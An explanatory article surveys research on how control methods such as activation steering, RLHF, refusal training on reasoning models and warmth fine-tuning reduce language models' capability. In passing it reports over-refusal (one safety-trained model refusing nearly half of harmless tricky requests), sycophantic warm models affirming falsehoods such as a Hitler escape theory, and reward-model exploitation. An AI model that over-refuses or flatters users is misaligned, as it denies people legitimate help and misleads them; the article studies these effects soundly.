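# Capability-behaviour trade-offs in controlling language models: why control methods must be measured before deployment

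## What it means to control a language model, and the argument for measuring the cost

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce an answer, a program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network gets both its knowledge and its habits from the same training on large amounts of text, and some of those habits are unwelcome. A model may insult a user, explain how to make a weapon, or ramble when a customer wanted one line. Developers therefore use control methods, which are techniques that change how a model behaves, such as a written instruction, more training, an edit to the network's internal numbers or a filter on its inputs or outputs.

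These techniques can also have unintended effects. A model that has learnt to refuse dangerous chemistry questions may also refuse harmless ones, and a model pushed towards a cheerful tone may make more arithmetic mistakes. Before releasing a controlled model, a developer has to ask how large these losses are and whether anyone can know that without testing.

### Four families of control method

*AI Steerability 360*, a software library from IBM Research (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), sorts control methods into families by where in the system the developer intervenes. In its notation, $p_\theta(x)$ represents a model with weights $\theta$ (the billions of numbers set during training) responding to a prompt $x$.

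A prompt changes only the input $x$. The developer puts an instruction such as "be concise" before the user's question, and the same network processes the longer text. Further training changes the weights $\theta$, using examples of the desired behaviour or rewards for answers that people rated highly. The new weights then apply to every question from every user, including questions unrelated to the intended behaviour.

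Activation steering edits the intermediate numbers that the network computes while producing an answer, without changing the prompt or the weights. The edit lasts only while the model runs, and the developer can adjust its strength.

Filters stand outside the model altogether. A separate program, often a smaller classifier, reads the user's request before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does, and blocks what it flags. A filter cannot make the model worse at algebra. It can withhold a correct piece of algebra, and that loss appears only when someone tests the model and the filter together. (Miehling and colleagues have a different fourth category, control of decoding, which changes how the program picks each token from the model's scores. It acts inside the loop that generates the text, where a filter waits at either end.)

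Developers often combine several control methods, and Miehling and colleagues warn that each method's contribution is poorly understood because the effects do not simply add up.

### Activations, features and steering

Activation steering works on a model's activations, which users never see. A model processes text in layers, and its activations are the numbers it holds for each token at each layer. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

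One common recipe, contrastive activation addition, goes as follows. The researcher collects pairs of answers to the same prompts, one answer showing the behaviour (flattering the user, say) and one showing its opposite. The researcher records the activations for each answer at a chosen layer, subtracts the second list from the first, and averages the differences over all the pairs. The result is a direction $v$. While the model generates text, the program replaces each activation $x$ at that layer with

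$$x' = x + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength; a negative value steers away from the behaviour. The same $\alpha$ may have a small effect in one model and a large effect in another, because activations differ in scale between models and between layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of the activations it modifies.

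A single activation seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to address this. It is trained to rewrite a list of activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and to rebuild the original from it. Each entry in the longer list is a feature. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a label, perhaps "legal language" or "refusal". Each feature also has its own direction among the original activations, so a developer can steer the model by raising or lowering chosen features. A label describes when a feature tends to be active, but steering with that feature may not change what the label names, or may change other things too.

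### Target behaviour, capability, side effect and trade-off curve

The target behaviour is whatever a control method is meant to produce or suppress. Capability is what a model can do correctly when its output is an attempt at the question, not a refusal or a change of subject. Researchers usually estimate capability by accuracy on tasks unrelated to the target behaviour.

A side effect is any change, good or bad, that a control method causes other than the change in the target behaviour. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, subtract the controlled model's score from the original model's score on the same questions, so a positive number is a loss and a negative number is a gain. Control methods do sometimes produce gains.

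The trade-off curve (or Pareto frontier) gives the best capability attainable at each level of the target behaviour. Miehling and colleagues plot a small one for a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters. They made the model's attention mechanism weigh the instructions in a prompt more heavily, and raised the strength of this change in steps from 5 to 30. At each step they scored how well the answers obeyed the instructions and how highly a second model rated their quality. A strength of around 10 to 15 gave the best balance. Beyond that, quality kept falling and obedience fell too. Those stronger settings lie off the curve, because a weaker one scored better on both measures.

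### A wrong answer, a refusal and an unreadable reply

Accuracy can be a misleading estimate of capability, as an exam question shows. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing papers, includes a question from the 2024 national examination for physicians that asks which of five professions may not draw blood even on a doctor's instruction: nurse, midwife, public health nurse, pharmacist or clinical laboratory technologist. The answer is the pharmacist.

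Suppose a developer tries three ways of making a model more careful about medical procedures and asks each version the question. The first wrongly picks the public health nurse. The second says it cannot advise on drawing blood and suggests asking a professional. The third writes, "Of these, only pharmacists lack the authority to take blood." The third answer is correct, but the scoring program looks for an option letter, the exact text of an option or a stock phrase such as "the answer is". It finds none of these, so the third version scores zero, the same as the other two.

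The benchmark deliberately counts refusals and unreadable replies as incorrect, so that every model faces the same 12,484 questions and none can raise its accuracy by abstaining. This rule is sensible for ranking models on an exam. But the resulting score doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals and unreadable replies, and a developer needs that distinction to know what a control method did to a model.

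Only the wrong choice is evidence of lost capability, and it is weak evidence until the developer checks that the original model got the question right. The refusal is an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a request that is safe to answer, and the model may still know the answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) separates declining from not knowing by asking the refused questions again with an instruction to answer. The unreadable reply shows that the model failed to keep to the required format, which would hardly bother a human reader but would cause an error in hospital software that expects a letter. All three are side effects and any of them can ruin a product, but they need different repairs, because making a model refuse less does not restore lost knowledge.

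A model can fail to give a valid answer on a large share of test items. *ManagerBench* (2025), a test in which a model must choose option A or option B, found that a Gemini model gave neither letter on 0.20% of items in one configuration and on 44.51% in another, which used a bounded thinking mechanism. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of what the model can do in the second configuration. Refusals can also be mistaken for formatting failures. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' work, reports that one such judge declined a quarter of the items in one task while another declined none on identical prompts. Testing software that counts those refusals as unreadable output reports a formatting problem that does not exist. Dropping the refused items does not solve this, because the items a model refuses are not a random sample of the test.

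The same question applies to published measurements of control methods. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, compared an automatic form of feature steering with a plain prompt and counted any response without a valid answer tag as incorrect. They report that such responses were mostly incoherent, so the choice is defensible, but their accuracy figures combine wrong answers with missing ones.

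### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the case for measurement is short.

1. A control method can reduce capability.
2. The size of the loss varies with the method, the model, the strength of the control and the task.
3. Nobody can yet predict the loss reliably enough to skip the test.
4. A decision to release the controlled model needs to know the size of the loss.

It follows that developers must measure the loss before deployment.

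One sound example is enough to establish the first premise, and there are several. In the comparison by Sprejer and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about 20 percentage points less accurate on general-knowledge questions with automatic steering than with a plain prompt. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a mean coherence score of 49.3 for steered responses, compared with about 88 for prompted ones.

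The second premise is that side effects vary between control methods and settings, so one published figure cannot serve all developers. The broadest evidence on methods comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested 23, including prompting and two kinds of further training, on two of Google's Gemma models. When a method's strength was adjustable, side effects generally grew as the target behaviour grew stronger. No activation steering method produced the target behaviour more strongly than the prompting baseline without also causing more side effects overall. This fits the earlier finding in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) that prompting steered best, further training came next and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

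The ranking is not firmly settled, because it depends on implementation details. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a better procedure for choosing and labelling features on the same benchmark, and brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA, a lightweight form of further training. How long the steering lasts also matters. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered an OLMo model only at the last token of the prompt and the first few of the answer, and kept most of the control over harmful requests while losing less capability than steering throughout. In one case, steering at a single token was enough for the model to begin with "Sorry" and continue refusing without further steering. No single capability loss can therefore be assigned to "activation steering" as a whole.

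In Raj's experiments, the effect of steering on capability varied between models and between tasks. He steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on seven behaviours and in both directions, and accepted a steering strength only if accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense stayed within a fixed loss budget. He then retested the chosen settings on fresh questions. With a budget of one percentage point, four of the five settings chosen for Mistral 7B passed on both behaviour and capability, while all three chosen for Llama 2 failed on capability. With a budget of three points, the chosen settings lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that the budget had not covered, by an average of 10.24 points. The arithmetic test had only 64 questions, and just 14 of the 56 results showed a clear fall, so the average is better taken as a sign of risk than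 as an estimate of its size. It does show that good results on the benchmarks the budget covers are weak evidence that other tasks are unaffected.

The third premise is the most likely to fail later, because better theory could overturn it, but current evidence supports it. Raj tested whether the angle between two behaviour directions predicts how much steering one behaviour disturbs the other, and found a rank correlation of 0.29 for the direction of the disturbance and almost none for its size. This result concerns spillover between behaviours, so it is only indirect evidence about capability. The retest is stronger evidence. Of the 24 settings that stayed within the one-point budget on the first sample of questions, only 9 did so on the second, although both samples came from the same benchmarks and had between about 1,200 and 1,500 questions each. Raj notes that his conservative statistical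 bounds may explain some of the failures. Even so, if direct measurements carry over this poorly at a tight tolerance, a prediction made without measurement deserves little trust.

The fourth premise is about decisions, and Raj's results illustrate it. When he allowed a loss of one point, the best admissible choice in 32 of 56 cases was to leave the steering off, and 9 steering settings held up on both behaviour and capability in the retest. When he allowed five points, his procedure selected some steering in all 56 cases, and 43 of those settings held up. How often the method is usable therefore depends on how much loss the developer will accept, and a developer cannot apply such a limit without knowing how large the loss is.

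Measuring the loss of capability is useful even when a control is not negotiable. A company that has resolved never to help with nerve agents will train its model to refuse regardless of how much capability the model loses, but the size of the loss still affects which method the company picks, how strongly it applies that method and what it tells its customers. The argument for measuring would fail if only one method existed, at one strength, and the company had to use it without exception, but few releases meet those conditions.

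If a developer measures the loss only after release, users would have a less capable model in the meantime, and their complaints would be a poor way to tell which of several controls caused it. Testing before release can take comparatively little work. Sprejer and colleagues needed only 171 exam questions, asked repeatedly under different conditions, to find a fall of 20 points, although detecting a loss of one or two points would take far more questions.

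### The strong claim and the weak claim

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate two claims. The strong claim is that any method that usefully changes a model's behaviour must make the model less capable. The weak claim is that a control method may make the model less capable, and that nobody knows whether it does, or by how much, until someone measures the effect.

Yang and colleagues found some support for the strong claim, since side effects grew with the target behaviour across many of the methods they tested. But they also found evidence against it, because some weak interventions improved scores on tasks unrelated to the target. When they reversed the direction of these interventions, the gains vanished or turned into losses, which suggests that the gains came from the particular concept and not from a general benefit of small disturbances. Combining methods can also help. Miehling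 and colleagues paired an attention edit with a decoding method and, in some settings, achieved a better balance between truthful and informative answers than either gave alone.

Every control method probably does damage if pushed hard enough, as a defender of the strong claim might reply, but this is much weaker than the strong claim itself. Developers want to know whether a useful amount of control does damage, and a single method that provides that much control without damage would be a counterexample.

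In their abstract, Sprejer and colleagues describe the trade-offs that mechanistic control methods face as "fundamental". Their conclusion repeats the sentence almost verbatim but drops "fundamental", then adds that more work must determine whether the trade-offs are fundamental or belong to "particular implementations and settings". The conclusion fits the evidence better, because the experiment covered one steering method at its default strength, one benchmark and one family of models. In both places, they call for the trade-offs to be characterised empirically before deployment.

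The case for measuring control methods before deployment holds even if control does not always reduce capability, because none of the four premises assumes that it does. The first says only that control can reduce capability, which allows for many cases where it does not. If a loss were proven inevitable, developers would still need to test whether it was half a point or twenty. The weaker claim may even be the better reason to test, since a developer who cannot tell in advance whether a control method will leave capability intact or ruin it has more to learn from a measurement than one who already expects some loss.

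## Training with human feedback and refusal examples

The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses when it is trained to behave as intended. Researchers have tried to measure it since at least 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They steered language models of several sizes towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, either by giving each model a prompt or by training it to imitate its own prompted answers. Small models became much worse at programming tests and large ones slightly better. The team concluded that modest interventions do not compromise the performance of large models.

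Developers soon moved to a stronger intervention, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model's weights so that it produces answers people rate highly. OpenAI published the first detailed account of the resulting loss of capability.

### How human feedback changes the weights

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, into a model they called InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by a team of about 40 contractors, using a dataset of some 13,000 prompts.

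The contractors then compared answers instead of writing them. For each prompt they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A second network, the reward model, learnt from these pairs to give any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Its training minimised the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

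where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above its rival.

In the last step the language model answered about 31,000 customer prompts repeatedly, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) moved the weights towards higher scores. Write $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for the model at the start of this step. The quantity to maximise was

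$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

The bracket contains the reward minus a penalty for answers that the starting model would have been unlikely to give. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The last term rewards the model for still predicting $z$ well, where $z$ is ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. In plain RLHF, $\gamma$ is zero, so this term disappears.

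With $\gamma$ at zero, the model learns only from answers to customers' prompts, so nothing in the objective directly preserves skills those prompts rarely require. Nearly half the prompts in the ranking data asked for freely generated text, while only 2.6% were closed question answering, where the answer has to come from a supplied passage.

### What InstructGPT lost, and the remedy

The losses appeared largely in such skills. Ouyang and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter model with and without a few solved examples in the prompt, and these are some of the scores:

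| Test | Solved examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Plain RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | yes | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | no | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (F1) | yes | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP (F1) | no | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English (BLEU) | yes | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| French to English (BLEU) | no | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
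| HellaSwag (% correct) | yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | no | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

SQuAD v2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some counting and comparing of numbers. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer, and BLEU is a similar measure for translations. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of several sentences best continues a description.

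Plain RLHF lowered every score in the table but raised scores on other tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of true answers rose from 28.4% to 75.5%. Accuracy at judging whether a conclusion follows from a passage rose from 61.4% to 71.1% with solved examples.

F1 also falls when a model adds extra words to a correct answer. Some of the drop in reading comprehension scores may therefore reflect a change of style that users would hardly mind. But the prompt included solved examples in the short format, and the 175-billion-parameter model still lost almost 18 points on SQuAD v2.

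The remedy was to set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and mix in eight passages of pretraining text for every practice answer, which doubled the training time. When the prompt included solved examples, this restored the SQuAD v2 score to GPT-3's level and raised the HellaSwag score above it. Without solved examples, the recovery was less consistent. The DROP score had fallen by over 14 points and regained about 2. A GPT-3 model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers scored 15.79 on DROP, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the decline.

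Ouyang and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler remedy, raising the penalty $\beta$ to keep the model closer to its starting point. On their 1.3-billion-parameter model, values up to 100 times the usual one never fully restored the lost scores, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to constrain how the model translates French. Even with the pretraining remedy, doubling the small model's training length brought its DROP and SQuAD v2 scores slightly below GPT-3's.

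Contractors still preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and the added pretraining text barely changed their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues worried about the alignment tax because it gives people an incentive to use the unaligned model wherever that model is more capable.

Some writers also count money and time as part of the "alignment tax". The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* estimates that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. A developer would pay this cost even if every benchmark score went up, so it should be counted separately from any loss of capability.

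### Large models that gained

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published a more favourable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Bai and colleagues used RLHF to train models of up to 52 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless, without mixing in pretraining text. On average across seven tests of knowledge, common sense and word prediction, small models lost accuracy, which the paper described as severe "alignment taxes". Models of 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no solved examples and stayed about the same when it did. TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, was the only test on which the large models did not improve. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already had extra training on code.

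Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training compromises capability, and for large models their answer was "an almost-categorical no". They expected that this was partly because larger networks are known to forget less when they learn something new, and they warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

Model size cannot fully explain why RLHF raises some models' benchmark scores and lowers others'. The largest InstructGPT model had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest, yet plain RLHF lowered its HellaSwag score from 78.1% to 74.3%, while Anthropic's large models improved on the same test. The two teams used different prompts, raters and training recipes, and nobody has isolated which of these caused the opposite results.

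If training improves a model's scores only on prompts without solved examples, the model has probably become better at recognising the task and may have gained no knowledge. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to elicit through prompts, given that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Solved examples partly unlock these abilities too, because they show the model what kind of answer the test requires.

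The online essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites RLHF as an example of alignment whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks, since it made models less toxic and developers adopted it because it also made them more useful. This seems right about the product as a whole, but a model can be more useful overall despite a 14-point fall on DROP, which few of those users would have noticed.

Bai and colleagues reported that, for much of the training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. On that relation, doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence. If capability depends on staying near the original model, later gains in good behaviour would reduce capability more than earlier gains of the same size, although Bai and colleagues did not test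 this link.

### Refusal training on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, reopened the question. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. To make such a model, developers take an ordinary one, reward or demonstrate extended working on problems, and then train it for safety.

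Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined that order of events in *Safety Tax*. They mainly studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. They measured reasoning on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). To measure safety, they asked the model 1,000 harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the replies. The harmful score is the percentage of replies judged harmful.

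Reasoning training had raised average accuracy from 40.76 to 63.40, but it had also raised the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4. The safety training was meant to bring the harmful score back down. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, on 1,000 examples for five epochs (passes through the data). Separate runs used two different datasets.

DirectRefusal, which the team built, pairs every harmful question with the same one-sentence reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a polite refusal. SafeChain, which another group built, pairs harmful questions with long reasoning that varies by question. For a request for classified details of FBI investigations, the reasoning covers why someone might want them, what the law says and what harm disclosure could do, and ends with a draft refusal.

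Training on DirectRefusal cut the harmful score from 60.4 to 0.8, but average reasoning accuracy fell from 63.40 to 32.49, lower than Qwen's accuracy before any reasoning training. The training took ten minutes on eight H200 processors. Training on SafeChain lowered the harmful score only to 30.8, but accuracy fell only to 56.31.

The drop with DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance. On MATH500 alone, the model went from 458 correct answers to 244. The drop in the SafeChain average is less certain, because nearly half of the 7-point loss comes from three problems on AIME24. That benchmark has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average, and the model's score on it fell from 40% to 30%.

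The accuracy figures also don't show why the model answered incorrectly. After training on 1,000 examples with one-line working, it may have stopped working through mathematics problems, or it may refuse some of them. Either problem would be easier to fix than lost knowledge. Huang and colleagues report accuracy but do not count refusals or compare the length of the working on the benchmarks.

They repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, using GPQA:

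| Model | GPQA before | GPQA, DirectRefusal | GPQA, SafeChain | Harmful score before | Harmful score, DirectRefusal | Harmful score, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's capability score by about one point and its harmful score by less than nine. It lowered LIMO32B's capability score by about eight points, and the harmful score rose slightly. A developer who had read only the DeepSeek32B result would have had no warning of this. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek32B lost less capability because SafeChain's text came from a larger DeepSeek model, so the training examples resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written.

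The SafeChain paper reported that its data improved safety and also raised scores on some reasoning benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that scores fell on all three of the reasoning benchmarks they used. However, they trained on a sample of 1,000 harmful questions rather than the full dataset, and differences like this may explain the disagreement.

Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off between reasoning and safety "seems to be" unavoidable with this sequence of training, but that goes beyond their evidence. They tested two datasets with one learning rate and one number of epochs, on three models with a common ancestor. They acknowledge that they used no reinforcement learning. They also did not mix reasoning problems into the safety training, which would be the obvious way to adapt the InstructGPT remedy.

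### Rewriting the safety data in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on Huang's remark about DeepSeek32B. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each word in the training answers. The weights need little adjustment if the model would already have written something similar, but more if the answers came from another model or a person. Xie and colleagues conjectured that this mismatch between the training answers and what the model would have written causes most of the safety tax.

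DGR therefore rewrites the safety examples before training. It prompts the target model to put each example's reasoning into its own words, and then to do the same for the final answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instruction instead of following it, a filter rejects it and DGR keeps the original text. Training then proceeds as before.

They tested s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, on GPQA, MATH500, school arithmetic (GSM8K) and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam across 14 disciplines. Its average accuracy was 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, and 48.7% after fine-tuning on the rewritten version. The rewriting thus avoided about three quarters of the loss, but accuracy still fell by 9 points. The model was also slightly less safe with the rewritten data, giving safe responses 96.3% of the time on average across three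 tests, compared with 99.5% with the original.

Results with two other datasets were less impressive. The model scored 21.1% after training on the original R1-ACT, whose reasoning follows a fixed three-step template, and 42.3% after training on the rewritten version. With STAR-1, whose reasoning is based on written policies, rewriting raised the score from 40.7% to only 44.1%. Rewriting therefore reduced the loss in all three cases but never eliminated it.

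Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning declined more the further training moved the model from its original outputs, which supports their conjecture. Rewriting DirectRefusal, however, also replaces 1,000 copies of one curt sentence with varied text, and the variety may help as much as the familiarity. Both datasets with a rigid pattern benefited far more from rewriting than STAR-1 did.

Some of the measured loss may also come from the test conditions. The evaluation allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4% of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. One plausible reason is that the reasoning model often reached the token limit before finishing. If so, the averages partly measure whether a model finishes within the limit.

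Ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals in these experiments, which suggests that developers may be training models much more than they need to. Xie and colleagues infer that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

### Removing the part of the update that does harm

Other researchers keep the data the same and change how training updates the weights. Each training step follows a gradient, which lists the direction and size of the change to each weight. If the gradient from safety training has a component that damages general ability, they can try to remove that component and keep the rest.

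In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) project the safety gradient into the null space of general tasks. For example, in a single layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, a change $\Delta W$ alters the output by $\Delta W h$. The null space contains the changes for which $\Delta W h = 0$ for every input that arises in general tasks. These changes leave the layer's output on those tasks the same, but can still alter its output for harmful requests.

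In their ICLR 2026 paper, Niu and colleagues claim to remove the trade-off between safety and capability, not just reduce it. They report the best safety results among the methods they compared, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics, code or instruction following. They used 40% of a public set of human safety judgements, without the large quantities of general-task data that other methods mix in. They also offer a proof that the method preserves the model's core capabilities. Such a proof can cover only the tasks that define the null space, so a developer still has to test abilities that those tasks do not represent.

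Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combine a looser constraint with a different kind of safety training. Their model first learns a pattern of safety reasoning from 100 examples. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning assesses the request, whether the text is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers something useful. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, though for safety the verifier is a language model. The training also includes mathematics, coding and general problems.

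At each step the program computes a safety gradient $g_s$ and a reasoning gradient $g_r$. To a first approximation, the safety update lowers reasoning performance by $-\eta\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when the two gradients pull against each other. When they do, the program replaces the safety gradient with

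$$\tilde g_s = g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r,$$

which removes exactly the part that opposes reasoning. When they do not conflict, $g_s$ stays as it is. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining loss depends only on terms in $\eta^2$, which are small when the steps are small. The proof bounds the tax without making it zero, and it concerns the kinds of problem that supply $g_r$.

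They tested the method on three models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen models on R1's output. The average capability score across two mathematics tests, two coding tests and MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, went from 45.94 to 47.39 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.50 to 64.82 for the one with 7 billion, and from 73.35 to 73.84 for the one with 14 billion. Average safety scores rose steeply for all three, from 44.03 to 92.80 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

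On these averages the tax has nearly vanished, but some individual tests show larger losses. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.76 to 33.73 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and small gains on three other tests made up for less than half of that. The 14-billion model lost 3 points on MMLU. Its average still rose, but would have fallen without the one extra problem it solved on AIME24. When Sun and colleagues switched off the gradient projection on the 7-billion model, MATH500 fell by 2.5 points and LiveCodeBench by 1.2. The projection therefore helps, but most of the coding loss occurs even when it is used.

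Over-refusal is the larger problem, and mathematics scores don't measure it. On three test sets of deliberately tricky but harmless requests, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67%. After safety training it refused 47.67%, or 22.33% when harmless examples were added to the training. The safety scores reported with the capability results match the version without those added examples, so the model whose capability average stayed at 64.82 appears to have refused nearly half of these harmless requests.

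This study and the one by Xie and colleagues both use the STAR-1 dataset, so their results can be roughly compared. Training on STAR-1 lowered the MATH500 score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model by 2.4 points in Sun's results, and that of s1.1-7B by 27.1 points in Xie's. The second loss is about eleven times the first, even though the dataset, the benchmark and the approximate model size are the same. The training details and token limits may differ.

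### Larger models

Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, using 15,000 training examples and 1,024 processors. Its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29, while its score on a test of whether the reasoning behind an answer is safe rose from 37.98 to 72.99. The small loss of capability fits the earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that large models lose less. But the main comparison for this model includes only one test of general capability, so it is unclear whether coding suffered as it did at 7 billion parameters. R1 also dates from January 2025 and is no longer near the frontier.

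The same comparison lists the released versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, which score 84.50 and 85.40 on MMLU. These scores don't show whether safety training reduced the models' capability, because there are no scores from before that training to compare them with. For closed models, normally only the developer has the earlier version needed to measure any loss.

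## Training a model to sound warm

Developers train models to adopt a particular tone, and this training can also affect the accuracy of the models' answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effect of a friendlier tone on five language models. The friendlier versions made more factual mistakes, but standard benchmarks showed little of this decline for most of the models.

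### Rewriting real replies in a warmer style

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users chose to share. Ibrahim and colleagues removed sexual and otherwise unsuitable content and sorted the rest into six types, including factual questions, requests for advice, code and refusals. They sampled equally from each type to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies.

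GPT-4o then rewrote every reply as if the user's closest friend were speaking. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions. The researchers told GPT-4o to express empathy, offer reassurance, use informal language and an inclusive "we", and validate the user's feelings without changing any facts. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

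They fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the result. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a much older model, to estimate how much more likely a reply is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two epochs and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with the version fine-tuned for two epochs. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

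The comparison used four sets of questions with known answers: TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MedQA, which has medical exam questions, and Disinfo, which has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods. The team drew 500 questions from each of the first three and reworded the medical ones to sound like chat, so that "a 15-year-old boy" might become "my brother". The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o accepted any reply that contained the correct answer.

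This judge disagreed with the two human raters on 10% and 14% of a sample of answers, both more than the average effect the study found. But if it made the same mistakes on warm and original replies, those mistakes would tend to hide a difference between the two rather than create one.

### How many errors warmth added

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between tests and models. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test, so the average relative increase was much larger, at 60.3%.

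One of the Disinfo questions asks whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina. The warm Mistral-Small replied that many people believe he escaped, and that declassified American documents support the idea. The original model answered that he had killed himself in his bunker, according to the University of Oxford press statement *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*.

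Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question, in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model, or said how much depended on the answer. When the user sounded sad ("I'm feeling down about everything lately"), the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 points to 11.9. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.24. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

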